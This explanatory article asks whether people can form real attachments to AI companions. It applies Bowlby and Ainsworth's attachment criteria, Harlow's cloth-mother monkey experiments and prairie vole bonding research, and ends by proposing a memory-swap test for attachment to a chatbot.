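# Can people form real attachments to AI systems? What research on biological bonding implies

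## What biologists mean by a bond and by an attachment

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that a person uses for an ongoing personal relationship, as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Apps such as Replika and Character.AI are made for this, but many people use a general assistant instead. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed survey answers from 467 British and American adults who talk to AI for social reasons. Three quarters named a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT or Gemini as their companion, and a fifth named a dedicated app.

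Some users call an AI system their best friend. Whether they can form a real attachment to it is partly a biological question. Well before chatbots could hold a conversation, biologists and psychologists worked out what ties an infant to its mother or an animal to its mate. Their criteria are specific enough for researchers to check whether a person's tie to software meets them.

How many people this concerns depends heavily on who counts as a user. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classed 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users", but a single use in the past six months for any of seven purposes was enough to qualify, and the most common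 purpose by far was entertainment. Only a fifth of that group, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to AI when lonely. Similarly, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 4% of American adults use chatbots for companionship, while a separate question found that 10% use them for emotional support or advice. For adults, the lower figures are therefore the better guide to companionship in the ordinary sense.

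Researchers disagree about whether people's ties to AI systems and robots count as attachments. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that people have attachment relationships with AI companions, with all four of the usual markers. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, endorse an earlier verdict that no tie between a human and a robot has yet qualified as an attachment. Robots and chatbots differ, but much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "attachment". Khan and Blagrove describe a review of thirty studies of attachment to robots, all of which relied on self-reports. The questionnaires included a romantic-love inventory, a scale of rapport with customer-service staff and a scale of attitudes to products. Two recent questionnaires are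 both called the "AI Attachment Scale" but group their questions into quite different components. A high score on one of these questionnaires could mean almost anything from "I would miss it" to "I like how it works", so the terms need to be defined first.

### Bowlby's control system

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby began by asking why a small child is so distressed by separation from its mother and, once she returns, so afraid of losing her again (quoted in Belsky and Cassidy, 1994). The theory he built with the developmental psychologist Mary Ainsworth was "an ethological approach to personality development" (Ainsworth and Bowlby, 1991), meaning that it drew on ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. The theory holds that the infant's tie to its mother has its own behavioural system, as basic as those for feeding or reproduction, rather than being a by-product of being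 fed. It also holds that natural selection favoured this system because infants who stayed close to a protector were more likely to survive.

Bowlby borrowed the design of the attachment system from engineering. As Khan and Blagrove summarise it, the system is a homeostatic controller, much like a thermostat, but it monitors how accessible a protective figure is instead of temperature. When its estimate of accessibility falls below a set-point, the system triggers behaviour that restores contact, such as crying, reaching, crawling after the mother or clinging to her. Bowlby's list of triggers includes danger, fatigue, illness, pain, hunger, unfamiliar surroundings, and a figure who is absent or does not respond. Once the figure is near and responsive enough to bring the estimate back over the set-point, the child stops seeking contact and goes back to playing.

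Bowlby first defined the set-point as physical closeness, and later as how available the child judges the figure to be. Most researchers now follow a further revision and define it as felt security. The change matters a good deal for a companion without a body, because software can be available to someone even though it can never be physically close in the way a mother is.

Human development supports the same conclusion. According to Ainsworth's *Attachments Beyond Infancy* (1989), babies can represent a caregiver who is out of sight from about the middle of the first year, which is also when separation distress starts. By three or four, children can grasp something of a parent's plans and tolerate longer absences because they trust the understanding between them. Older children and adults can feel close to someone who is far away. An adult's attachment system therefore depends largely on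 expectations about whether someone will be available and will respond.

This description doesn't require the expectation to be correct or the figure to care. Khan and Blagrove remark that a distressed user at three in the morning is tired and alone, two of the conditions that activate the attachment system, and that a chatbot will answer at that hour. It is an empirical question whether the human attachment system responds to such an answer as a sign of a protective figure. In the Elon survey, 51% of companion users agreed that talking to AI helps them feel better when they are stressed or upset. One would expect this result if AI served them as a safe haven, the figure a person turns to for comfort when frightened, ill or upset, but also if AI were merely soothing, as a walk or a hot bath is.

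### Ainsworth's criteria

Ainsworth's 1989 article supplies the definitions that most later writers use. She starts from the wider category of the affectional bond, a lasting tie to someone who counts as "a unique individual" and whose place no one else could take. An attachment is one kind of affectional bond. She gives her criteria in running prose; Khan and Blagrove number five for the bond and add the sixth that makes it an attachment:

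1. The tie persists.
2. It is specific to one figure, whom nobody else can simply replace.
3. It matters emotionally.
4. The person wants to stay near the figure or in contact with them.
5. Separation against the person's will causes distress.
6. The person looks to the figure for security and comfort, and with that security can go off and do other things.

Ainsworth also mentions pleasure or joy at reunion, which the numbered version leaves out. She qualifies the sixth criterion because some children are insecurely attached and get little comfort from the parent they seek. To meet it, a person only has to seek a closeness that would bring security if they found it.

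The sixth criterion covers both a safe haven and a secure base. The safe haven is seen when a person is distressed, while the secure base is a figure whose availability gives a person the confidence to explore and act alone when nothing is wrong. A claim of attachment needs evidence of both, and the secure base is harder to establish for AI companions. Even De Freitas, who thinks companions provide a secure base, calls this the most tentative part of his case.

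Applied strictly, the criteria sometimes conflict with ordinary usage. A mother has a bond to her baby but is not attached to it, because however devoted she is, she does not normally rely on the baby for her own security. Soldiers who served together may well be attached to each other, since each feels safer when the other is there. A patient can be attached to a therapist, and Bowlby thought a good therapist should be a source of security for the patient. The patient is not meant to provide security in return.

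Many AI users do not meet the second criterion. One respondent to an Elon University survey said they would drop their current tool "for a better one with zero emotional response". Of the companion users in that survey, 36% said they would not miss talking to AI about personal matters at all, while 24% said they would miss it a lot. Any attachments in the sample are probably among that 24%, though missing a service is much weaker than grieving for a particular partner whom no other could replace.

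### The social bond

Ethologists and neuroscientists who study animals cannot use questionnaires, and they arrived at a different concept. They define a social bond as a lasting preference for one particular partner (selectivity) whose presence regulates the individual's bodily and emotional state (regulation).

Selectivity means that the animal prefers this partner to an equally capable alternative. A test of selectivity has to offer that alternative, because an animal that spends all day beside its only cage-mate shows only that it is sociable. Time together is a poor measure of preference in humans too. Khan and Blagrove point to the first long-term study of how infants form attachments, in which the person an infant singled out was not reliably the one who did most of the feeding and washing. Hours spent with a chatbot are weak evidence of selectivity for the same reason.

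Regulation means that the partner has a measurable effect on the body. The idea goes back to Myron Hofer's experiments on rats, which showed that a mother regulates her pups' heart rate, heat production and metabolism, each through a separate sensory channel such as warmth or touch. When she leaves, the pups lose several regulators at once. In adults, the best-known form of regulation is stress buffering, in which the body's stress response is smaller when a particular partner is present.

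Four substances recur in this research. Oxytocin, a hormone that also carries signals within the brain, takes part in birth, nursing and social bonding. Dopamine, a brain signal involved in reward and motivation, helps create a preference for one partner over others. The body's own opioids, which are morphine-like substances, dull pain, and a drop in their activity contributes to the distress of separation. The body releases the hormone cortisol under stress, and researchers measure it in saliva to see whether a partner's presence has reduced the stress response.

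None of these is a test for a bond by itself. In *The Neurobiological Basis of Love*, Shih, Kuo and colleagues (2022) pooled twelve brain-imaging studies of maternal love and nine of passionate love. Both kinds of love were associated with activity in the ventral tegmental area, a small midbrain region rich in dopamine cells, although the overlap appeared only under the more lenient of two statistical thresholds. This region is part of the brain's reward system, which also responds to money and cocaine. If a scan showed that system responding to a chatbot, it would show that the user found the chat rewarding, but not that they had formed a bond.

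A social bond and an attachment are different, and one can exist without the other. Attachment is defined by its function, which is to provide security, and it shows most clearly when something goes wrong. A social bond is defined by the partner's effects on the body, which can be measured even when nothing is wrong. Khan and Blagrove put particular weight on this bodily regulation when the partner is artificial, because selectivity is easy to fake. An app that stores a user's history and greets them by name will appear to have a special relationship with them. This is a reasonable concern, but regulation alone isn't enough to show a bond, since a hot bath also lowers stress. The effect counts towards a bond only if it depends on this partner and would be weaker with another, so a test of regulation has to compare partners, just as a test of preference does.

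It is also less clear what "this partner" refers to when the partner is software. A vole's mate is one animal, but an AI companion consists of an underlying model, a character and a stored history of conversations, and the company that runs it can change any one of these without changing the others.

### Ties that run one way

One difference Ainsworth draws between a relationship and an affectional bond is that a relationship is dyadic, meaning that it belongs to a pair, whereas a bond is "characteristic of the individual, not the dyad". The bond exists in how one person represents the other. This answers the objection that a bond takes two. For example, an infant is attached to its mother, but the mother is not, in the strict sense, attached to her infant.

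Ainsworth's definition does not require attachment to be mutual, so it leaves open the possibility of attachment to an unresponsive or indifferent figure. Others have inferred from it that such attachments exist, or that software could be the figure, but she did not say so. Three pages later, she writes that bonds pertain to an individual in a dyadic relationship with "another specific person", and a chatbot is not a person. The context makes this restriction somewhat weaker, because she is explaining why a teenager cannot be attached to a gang and is therefore emphasizing one specific partner rather than a group. She also writes about bonding in rats and baboons elsewhere in the article.

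The best precedent for the inference comes from research on religion. Khan and Blagrove cite work by Pehr Granqvist and colleagues, who went through the criteria one at a time and concluded that believers' relationships with God satisfy them, although God has no body and, in Khan and Blagrove's description, does not reciprocate. Believers would dispute the lack of reciprocation, which is a serious problem for the comparison, because they are convinced that God hears them and cares. The case shows that the figure need not be physically present, but not that people attach to a figure they believe to be indifferent.

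Sahandi and Banks sorted 467 users into five profiles by how they related to their AI. Their results suggest that users can reach deep companionship without believing the AI has feelings or consciousness. The study used a questionnaire about companionship and did not test what users do when frightened, so it cannot establish attachment. The results do count against the idea that people grow close to AI only because they mistake it for something that feels.

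Much of the argument over one-sided ties is also confused because "reciprocal" has two meanings. If a user types that her mother is in hospital and a companion app replies with a sympathetic question about the operation, De Freitas would call the app reciprocal. He defines the term as whether the target "can respond contingently to the individual", so AI companions get the same tick in his comparison as pets and humans. When Ainsworth calls a marriage reciprocal, she means that each partner at times looks to the other as the stronger one and receives care. The hospital exchange is not reciprocal in that sense. The app may store what the user wrote and so answer differently tomorrow, but it will not need her comfort next week, and nobody has shown that it has anything to lose if she stops writing. A critic who says that AI cannot reciprocate in Ainsworth's sense therefore does not contradict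 De Freitas, and his tick is not evidence against that objection.

A contingent response is a reply that depends on what the other has just done, whether or not the replier has anything at stake. Reciprocity is a two-way tie in which each partner changes the other and has something at stake. Chatbots are very good at contingent responses, far better than a celebrity on a screen, who doesn't reply to fans individually.

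### Three senses of "real"

"Is it real?" can be a question about the feeling, about the kind of tie, or about the other party.

A tie can be real in the sense that the person feels it. Sahandi and Banks defend AI companionship in this sense, describing such bonds as valid subjective experiences and rejecting the view that they are errors. People's own reports are decent evidence of what they feel, since feeling comforted is not very different from being comforted.

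People's behavior and bodily responses show whether a tie meets the criteria for an attachment or a social bond. The relevant behavior is what they do when they are frightened, when the partner disappears, or when someone offers them a substitute. Self-report is much weaker evidence, because people's feelings don't always match the criteria. Someone can be infatuated after one evening, before the tie has had time to persist. Ainsworth also notes that the attachment between spouses tends to outlast a divorce, even one that they badly wanted.

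A tie can also be truly mutual, but measuring the user can't establish this because it depends on facts about the partner. In the Elon survey, 36% of companion users agreed that AI cares about their well-being, but their agreement is evidence about the users rather than the AI.

One respondent in that survey wrote that confiding in AI had something in common with friendship and led to deeper conversations, but that the AI did not care about them and was only "good at making me feel like it does". By this account, the relationship is real in the first sense, as a feeling, but not in the third, as a mutual bond. We can't tell whether it is real in the second sense, because the respondent did not say whether they would go to the AI when frightened, or would be just as content with a different one.

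## Infant monkeys that clung to cloth mothers

When Bowlby put forward his theory, most psychologists thought a baby comes to love its mother because she relieves its hunger, thirst and pain. The American psychologist Harry Harlow tested this by taking newborn rhesus monkeys from their mothers and giving them dummies instead. The dummies could not see, hear or respond, so the experiments also show how little it takes to trigger a young primate's attachment system, which is why people now cite them in arguments about chatbots.

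### Milk or cloth

While rearing monkeys in a nursery for other research, Harlow noticed that they clung to the cloth diapers on their cage floors and threw tantrums when staff removed the diapers for washing. In the experiment he then ran, described in *The Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958), each of eight newborns lived in a cage with two "surrogate mothers", one of bare wire mesh and one covered in terry cloth. Four infants got their milk from a bottle in the cloth figure and four from one in the wire figure.

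All the infants spent far more time on the cloth figure, including the second four, which fed from the wire one. If infants simply loved whatever fed them, those four should have preferred the wire figure. They also lost interest in it as they grew older, when learning through hunger should have strengthened the tie. Harlow later gave both figures to monkeys that had spent their first eight months without either. They settled at about nine hours a day on the cloth figure and less than an hour and a half on the wire one. He put the nine hours at about half of what the original infants spent, so those infants clung to cloth for some 18 hours a day.

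Clinging might only show that terry cloth is pleasant to lie on, so the fear tests are better evidence of attachment. Harlow's *Love in Infant Monkeys* (1959) describes one in which a mechanical teddy bear advanced on the infant while beating a drum. The infants fled to the cloth figure, regardless of which figure fed them. Some ran blindly to the wire figure at first but soon left it for the cloth one. After clinging to the cloth figure and rubbing against it, an infant would turn to look at the bear and sometimes go over to investigate.

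Harlow put infants in an unfamiliar room full of objects for three minutes at a time, with the cloth figure present on alternate visits. When it was there, they rushed to it and clung. After a few sessions they began to explore, handling objects between trips back to the figure. Without it they froze, rocked or screamed. In the 1958 paper, which had results from four infants, the figure's presence halved their distress scores. In the 1959 article, the difference was nearly threefold. The wire figure gave no comfort, even to infants raised with only a wire figure. A cloth diaper also lay in the room at every session, and the infants often clutched it, but it never calmed them.

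The cloth figure fit Ainsworth's criteria well. Infants used it as a safe haven in the bear test and as a secure base in the strange room. They wanted to be near it and became distressed without it. The tie also lasted, since infants that lost the figure at five and a half months responded to it almost as strongly 18 months later.

Specificity is the criterion these monkeys may not have met. Their preference for cloth over wire doesn't settle it, because only the cloth figure was comfortable to hold. Familiarity clearly mattered, as monkeys raised without a surrogate got no comfort from the cloth figure at first. The closest thing to a test between cloth figures happened by accident. The first infant was born a month early, before Harlow's team had made a face for its surrogate, so the head was a plain wooden ball. After 180 days the team gave this infant two new cloth figures with painted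 faces. It turned both heads round to the blank side, did so again whenever the experimenter turned them back, and eventually began pulling the heads off. The infant seemed loyal to its original surrogate, but it may only have learned that faces are blank, and this was a single monkey.

Infant monkeys also returned to surrogates that had hurt them. *Rigorous Experiments on Monkey Love* (Suomi, van der Horst and van der Veer, 2008) records the memories of Stephen Suomi, a student of Harlow's. Harlow wanted to produce mental disturbance in infants, so he built surrogates that shook them off, flung them away with a catapult or pushed out spikes. Each time, the infants went back as soon as the surrogate returned to normal. Similarly, a user's return to an AI companion is poor evidence that it treats them well. These experiments were cruel. Popular Science reports that John Gluck, who trained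 under Harlow, later decided that separating parent and child was too cruel to inflict on monkeys. He has also argued that continuing such work is unethical.

### What became of the monkeys

In 1958 Harlow thought that an infant's love for a cloth surrogate was about as strong as love for a real mother, though he had watched only two infants with their real mothers. Arling and Harlow later reported, in *Effects of social deprivation on maternal behavior of rhesus monkeys*, that females raised without mothers or playmates were markedly worse mothers than females from the wild, and that their infants played less and were unusually aggressive. According to Harlow and Suomi (1971), in *Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys*, most such "motherless mothers" ignored or abused their first babies, and several killed them. If a baby kept struggling for contact, its mother often came to accept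 it from about the fourth month. She then usually cared adequately for later babies, though her sexual behaviour remained abnormal.

The nursery monkeys that grew up badly had a cloth surrogate and no company, and either could explain the outcome. They could see and hear other monkeys but not touch them, which Suomi calls "de facto isolation". Popular retellings tend to present the outcome as what happens to monkeys with cloth mothers. Separating the two explanations requires studying monkeys that had both a surrogate and company.

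Harlow and Suomi studied four female monkeys that were separated from their mothers at birth, spent 30 days in the nursery and then lived with simple cloth surrogates, but also played with one another for two hours a day. They developed fairly normally, which suggests that isolation caused most of the social damage in the other animals. Scientific American's *Social Deprivation in Monkeys* (1962) had already raised the possibility that peers matter even more than mothers.

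Even together, a surrogate and playmates do not replace a mother. Conti, Hansman and colleagues (2012), in *Primate Evidence on the Late Health Effects of Early Life Adversity*, analysed the health records of 231 monkeys that experimenters had randomly assigned at birth to grow up with their mothers, with peers, or with peers and a surrogate. Growing up without a mother did lasting harm to the monkeys' health, and a normal social life later did not make up for it.

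### Movement, dogs and younger companions

A cloth surrogate does almost nothing that a living mother does, but later experiments made it move. Harlow found that infants preferred a rocking surrogate to a still one. In 1975, William Mason and Gershon Berkson reported that infants with moving surrogates did not develop the habitual body-rocking common among those with stationary ones. However, Brunelli, Blake and Willits (2014), in *Effects of a mechanical response-contingent surrogate on the development of behaviors*, cite the same experiment as evidence that movement may not make infants explore more, and note that both groups sucked their fingers and toes equally.

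Mason also raised monkeys with dogs. Wood, Mason and Kenney (1979), in *Contrasts in visual responsiveness and emotional arousal between rhesus monkeys*, showed coloured slides to young monkeys that had grown up with either a dog or an inanimate surrogate. The dog-raised monkeys looked more often and for longer, and reacted much more to new and complex pictures. Both groups had lived in outdoor cages with plenty to see, so the companion probably made the difference. It is hard to say which of the dog's traits mattered, because a dog responds to what a monkey does but also moves about, starts interactions and wants things for itself.

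Brunelli and colleagues came closer to testing contingent response alone. They gave woolly surrogates to twelve nursery infants that lived in pairs. For six infants, pressing a patch on the surrogate started a vibrating heartbeat, and squeezing a pacifier played a recorded call from a mother monkey. The other six had surrogates that looked the same but did neither. The two groups did not differ on any measured behaviour. However, wires came loose and batteries failed, and with six infants in each group the study could have detected only a large effect. The result is weak evidence that contingent response makes no difference, but it does not support the idea that a machine becomes a better mother by responding to the infant.

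Live interaction did have an effect in *Neonatal face-to-face interactions promote later social behaviour in infant rhesus monkeys* (2016). Human caregivers covered their faces while giving some nursery infants extra handling, and gave others the same handling with eye contact and lip-smacking, a friendly gesture among macaques. At two months, only the infants who had face-to-face contact looked longer at a video of monkeys than at one of geometric shapes.

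Harlow and Suomi's attempts to rehabilitate isolated monkeys provide the best evidence that comfort and development are different things. They first gave heated cloth surrogates to four monkeys that had spent six months in total isolation. Within days the monkeys were seeking contact, and their disturbed behaviour declined. When the experimenters then housed them in pairs, they began to play, though clumsily, but they showed no marked improvement over the next six months. Normal monkeys of the same age were also poor companions for isolates, because they attacked them.

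Pairing isolates with younger monkeys worked far better. Harlow and Suomi introduced four other isolates, six months old, to the four three-month-old surrogate-raised females. At first they met for two hours a day, three days a week. The isolates huddled in a corner, and the younger monkeys went over and clung to them. Within a week the isolates were clinging back, and within two weeks they were playing. By the age of one, the isolates explored and played about as much as their companions. *Monkey Psychiatrists*, another report on this kind of therapy, also describes disturbed behaviour almost disappearing within six months.

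Harlow and Suomi thought the younger monkeys succeeded because they offered contact without aggression and play that grew more complex as they matured. A cloth surrogate could offer only the contact. The younger monkeys also began to clasp themselves a little more, a habit they may have picked up from the isolates.

### Chatbots as cloth mothers

Sarah Greenberg, a therapist who works in technology and AI, compares AI to the cloth mother in her Psychology Today column *What 70 Years of Research Tells Us AI Can't Replace*. "Let's not scale the cloth monkey," she writes. She worries most about AI that imitates relationships with young children, and cites the toy company Mattel's 2025 plan to put OpenAI's technology into toys, which Mattel then delayed indefinitely. The psychiatrist Matthew Romanelli, in *Is "empathic AI" just emotional catfishing?*, suggests that therapy bots may be "the cloth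 mother of mental healthcare", better than nothing but less than the real thing.

Greenberg is right to worry most about small children, since the monkeys were infants too. But she blames the cloth surrogate for the monkeys' later failure to socialise and their neglect of their own young, and concludes, "We've already run this experiment." No one has, since Harlow's most damaged animals had no parents or playmates, whereas a toddler with a talking toy usually has both. On the monkey evidence, the danger is greatest for a child whose toy stands in for missing people. Romanelli's more modest version of the argument fits the results better, particularly those of Conti and colleagues. However, he applies it mostly to adults, and none of these experiments gave a surrogate to an adult.

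Most AI users are teenagers or adults who grew up among people and still have human ties. For them, the more likely risk is that an AI companion takes time and affection away from those ties. Harlow's experiment could not test this because his infants had no companions. The infants in Brunelli's study each had a cage-mate. Those with surrogates were friendly towards their cage-mate in about 11% of the observation intervals, compared with 19% for infants without surrogates, and clung to it half as often. They also explored and foraged more. Less clinging is an improvement for nursery monkeys, since pairs that cling constantly are slow to develop. The researchers could not tell whether the infants were friendly towards the surrogate instead, and their comparison group came from an earlier year. Still, the result suggests that a surrogate can take over part of a living companion's role, and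 that this can be good or bad depending on what the companion was providing.

Touch is a bigger obstacle to the comparison. The infants preferred Harlow's cloth figure because they could hold it, and nobody can hold a chatbot. In a less famous test, some months after separating infants from their cloth figure, Harlow put it back in the strange room under a clear plastic box. The infants were frustrated at first, but they soon began to explore from the box and bring objects to it. They were only slightly more distressed than when they could touch the figure, and far calmer than when it was absent. But they had already spent more than five months clinging to it, and an AI companion has no such history of physical contact with its user. Words may comfort people in some of the ways cloth comforted the monkeys, but experiments on infant macaques cannot show that.

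A chatbot can also do things no surrogate could, such as disagree, ask hard questions and make a conversation more demanding, which is closer to what the younger monkeys did for the isolates. Whether a companion does this or only soothes depends on how a company builds it and how a person uses it. Harlow and Suomi judged their therapy partly by whether the isolates could play with other monkeys. A comparable test of an AI companion would measure how lonely users get on with other people after some months, as well as how they feel while chatting.

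## Prairie voles and the brain chemistry of preferring one partner

Harlow never gave his monkeys a planned choice between two equally soft mothers, so his experiments could not show whether an infant wanted one particular figure. Biologists who study bonds between mates have a standard test that offers this kind of choice. They usually run it on the prairie vole, a small North American rodent that pairs off and raises its young with one partner. Trappers in the wild caught mating pairs of prairie voles in the same trap more often than chance would predict, but they caught the closely related meadow voles alone. Ordinary laboratory mice don't form such bonds as adults, so much of the research on the chemistry of preferring one individual uses prairie voles.

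### The partner-preference test

Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*. A vole that has never mated lives for a week with an unfamiliar vole of the opposite sex. The experimenters then tether this partner at one end of a three-part enclosure and a stranger of the same sex as the partner, and of similar age and size, at the other. The test animal starts in the middle and can move freely for three hours. Observers later use video to time how long it huddled side by side with each tethered vole and to count how often it lunged at them. The tethered voles cannot follow the test animal, so it controls how much time it spends with each.

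A group of voles shows a partner preference if its members huddle reliably longer with their partners than with strangers. In *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026) also scored each animal from 1 (all side-by-side contact with the partner) to −1 (all with the stranger). They counted a male as preferring his partner if he scored above 0.5.

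Partner preference is only one sign of a bond. Tickerhoof and Smith (2017), in *Vasopressinergic Neurocircuitry Regulating Social Attachment in a Monogamous Species*, name three behaviours that characterise a pair bond: partner preference, aggression towards strangers and shared care of the young. *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding* adds distress on separation and a preference, though not an exclusive one, for mating with the partner. The preference test is also ambiguous, because a vole may stay with its partner out of attraction to the partner or wariness of the stranger.

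### How one partner becomes rewarding

Until recently, the standard account was roughly that when two voles mate, their brains release dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the reward system deep in the forebrain. Oxytocin was thought to act in the same region and, together with dopamine, to tie the feeling of reward to that particular partner.

Much of the evidence came from drug experiments. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, a 2026 review, describes how female voles preferred a partner male to a stranger after researchers infused oxytocin into their brains. A drug that blocks oxytocin prevented this. Vasopressin, a hormone that differs from oxytocin in only two of its nine building blocks, seems to matter more in males. If researchers block one of its receptors (the proteins through which a hormone acts on cells) before a male mates, he may form no preference and may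 not attack strangers. Anatomy also supports a role for oxytocin, because prairie voles have many more oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens than promiscuous vole species do.

Dopamine acts through two families of receptors, D1 and D2. Blocking D2 receptors during a vole's first mating hinders it from forming a partner preference. D1 receptors are involved in aggression towards strangers, and activating them early can prevent a bond.

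Pierce, Protter and colleagues (2024), in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects the selective nature of pair bonds*, recorded dopamine release in 11 bonded voles, using a sensor in the nucleus accumbens that glowed more brightly as dopamine rose. The voles had learned to press one lever to open a door to their partner and another to open a door to a stranger. Dopamine rose more for the partner than for the stranger when the voles pressed the lever, when the door opened, and when they sniffed or huddled with the other vole. They pressed the two levers equally often, so differences in effort don't explain this. Pressing for a partner, but not for a stranger, also released more dopamine than pressing for food.

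This is good evidence that the reward system responds differently to a bonded partner, but dopamine and behaviour did not always match. After four weeks apart, the dopamine difference had disappeared, yet the voles still huddled with and sniffed their old partner more often than the stranger. Pierce and colleagues had no comparison group of pairs that stayed together, so the passage of time, rather than separation, might explain the change. Blocking either family of dopamine receptors also left an existing preference intact, although blocking D1 receptors made the voles press less for both partner and stranger. In an established bond, dopamine seems to affect how hard a vole will work for company more than which vole it chooses to huddle with.

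The brain's own opioids probably supply some of the pleasure. Lahousen, Unterrainer and Kapfhammer (2019), in *Psychobiology of Attachment and Trauma*, attribute the desire for contact to dopamine and the enjoyment of it to opioids, with oxytocin and vasopressin directing both towards one individual. But Petersson and Uvnäs-Moberg (2024), in *Interactions of Oxytocin and Dopamine*, describe how dopamine and oxytocin stimulate each other's release, which makes their roles hard to separate.

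### Voles that bonded without oxytocin receptors

Berendzen and colleagues tested the standard account by using CRISPR gene editing to breed voles with no working oxytocin receptor. They made three lines with different mutations and divided the work among three laboratories. About a hundred of these voles took the partner-preference test after a week with a mate. Males and females of all three lines huddled more with their partners than with strangers, much as normal voles did. They also attacked strangers more than partners, except for the males of one line, which showed no clear difference.

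The mutants could also raise young, though with more difficulty. Mothers without the receptor weaned fewer pups per litter, and the pups were lighter, probably because the mothers released less milk. In mice, by contrast, every pup of a mother without the receptor dies soon after birth.

Several explanations could reconcile this surprising result with decades of drug studies. The drugs may have acted on receptors other than the oxytocin receptor. Oxytocin may also work partly through vasopressin receptors, which these voles still had. Or a brain that develops without the oxytocin receptor may compensate in some other way. Berendzen and colleagues found no extra oxytocin or vasopressin in the mutants, but they could not exclude subtler changes. Zoe Donaldson, the senior researcher on the dopamine study, told The Transmitter, in *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying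 their friendships*, that findings from transgenic animals need "a pinch of salt" because of possible compensation. Compensation is a serious possibility, because reducing the receptor in the nucleus accumbens alone does disrupt bonding.

A week together could also have hidden a delay, since a normal female forms a preference within about six hours. Later experiments on the same mutants did find delays, most clearly in friendships. Prairie voles form selective ties with same-sex companions as well as with mates. Sanders, in an account for UC Berkeley, describes how Alexis Black, Annaliese Beery and colleagues there tested these friendships in three ways:

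- **Speed.** Normal voles preferred a companion to a stranger after 24 hours together. The mutants showed no preference at that point and took up to a week to form one.
- **Keeping track of a friend.** The researchers put established friends into a set of connected rooms with other voles. Normal voles stayed near their friends at first and mingled later, whereas the mutants mixed with everyone from the start.
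- **Effort.** Normal females pressed a lever more often to reach a friend than to reach a stranger. Mutant females did not, although they still pressed more for a mate than for a stranger.

The mutants were also less aggressive towards strangers and less inclined to avoid them. Beery concludes that oxytocin affects whom voles are social with more than how social they are. This slightly oversimplifies the findings, because the abstract of the study, *Oxytocin receptor absence reduces selectivity in peer relationships*, reports that the mutants also found company in general less rewarding.

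The results for mates are more mixed. Sanders reports that in earlier work from the same group, mutants took about twice as long as normal voles to bond with a mate. But Long and colleagues found that mutant females preferred their partners at six hours, as early as normal females do. These females were less likely than normal ones to enter the stranger's compartment, so wariness of new males may have contributed to their preference. Among males tested after five days, all ten normal animals preferred their partner, but three of the nine mutants strongly preferred the stranger. With so few animals, that proportion is uncertain.

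The older account treated oxytocin almost as a switch for bonding. Devanand Manoli, whose laboratory bred the mutant voles, now separates bonding into forming a tie with one animal and rejecting others, and he thinks the oxytocin receptor matters particularly for the rejection. The 2023 result suggests that no single molecule or pathway accounts for social attachment, according to *Fresh questions about oxytocin as the 'love hormone' behind pair bonding* (Marks, 2023). The drug experiments still show that extra oxytocin can help bring about a preference for a partner, even though voles can form one without the receptor.

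### Does chatting with an AI release oxytocin?

Attachment to AI has a simple explanation in which a warm chat releases oxytocin and the oxytocin bonds the user to the chatbot, but both claims are weak. The explanation fits the popular picture of oxytocin. Sanders notes that people know it as the "cuddle" hormone, and that popular advice recommends raising it by touching friends, listening to music and exercising.

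Supporting the first half would require measuring oxytocin while people talk to a language model, and it is not clear that anyone has done this. Khan and Blagrove cite hormone studies with robots, including one that compared a dog with a robotic replica by measuring oxytocin in urine. But people can stroke a robot dog, so a result from one would not apply to text on a screen.

Even a good study of this kind would face a measurement problem. The brain releases some oxytocin into the blood and some within its own tissue, where it could affect bonding. The two releases often happen together, but not always, and according to Petersson and Uvnäs-Moberg, only small amounts cross between blood and brain. They describe a social defeat experiment, in which an animal loses a fight to another. Oxytocin rose in parts of the brain but did not change in the blood. A blood sample taken after a chat could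 therefore miss a rise in the brain, or show a rise that did not occur there.

Urine and saliva also come from outside the brain. The kidneys filter urine from the blood over hours, so a sample reflects both the conversation and whatever else the person did in that time. Saliva is easier to collect at short intervals, which helps with timing. Fluid from around the brain and spinal cord is a more direct source, but collecting it usually means putting a needle into the lower back, which would disrupt a relaxed conversation.

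Giving people oxytocin as a nasal spray does not solve the problem. A well-known 2005 experiment found that the spray made people more trusting, but later studies have not always replicated the effect. Some researchers suspect that the sprayed hormone enters the bloodstream rather than the brain.

Even a proven rise in oxytocin in the brain would not show a bond, any more than activity in the reward system would. Petersson and Uvnäs-Moberg list eating, exercise, music, massage, meditation and playing games among the things that release oxytocin, and they describe a rise in women who looked at pictures of babies. These responses are hardly evidence that people bond with a meal or a photograph. In the vole experiments, researchers inferred a bond from the animal's choice between partner and stranger, never from the hormone alone.

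A study that found no oxytocin response to chatbots would also not prove that people cannot bond with them, because mutant voles without the oxytocin receptor still bonded.

### Swapping a companion's memory

Khan and Blagrove propose adapting the partner-preference test to artificial partners by moving the history of the relationship from one to another. They have robots in mind, but the idea suits chatbots even better. Imagine a man who has talked most evenings for a year to a companion called Iris. The company that runs the app offers him three versions, which match in speed, voice and price:

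1. His own Iris, unchanged.
2. Iris with her memory erased. The underlying model and the character are the same, but there is no record of him.
3. A newly created copy of Iris, into which the company has loaded the saved year of conversations.

Each evening for a month he may talk to only one of them, and the researchers record which he picks and how long he stays. The restriction matters because Pierce and colleagues attribute their voles' equal lever-pressing for strangers and partners to access that took little effort and did not require a choice. Most AI companions are also easy to reach, and using one does not mean giving up another.

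If he is as content with the erased Iris as with his own, he has shown that he likes companions of this kind, but not that he prefers a particular one.

If he avoids the erased version but picks the loaded copy as readily as the original, he is attached to the character and their shared past, whichever copy has them. But he may only be avoiding having to explain his job and his divorce again. To check, the researchers can give the saved conversations to a different character. If he is equally happy with her, he values being known more than he values Iris.

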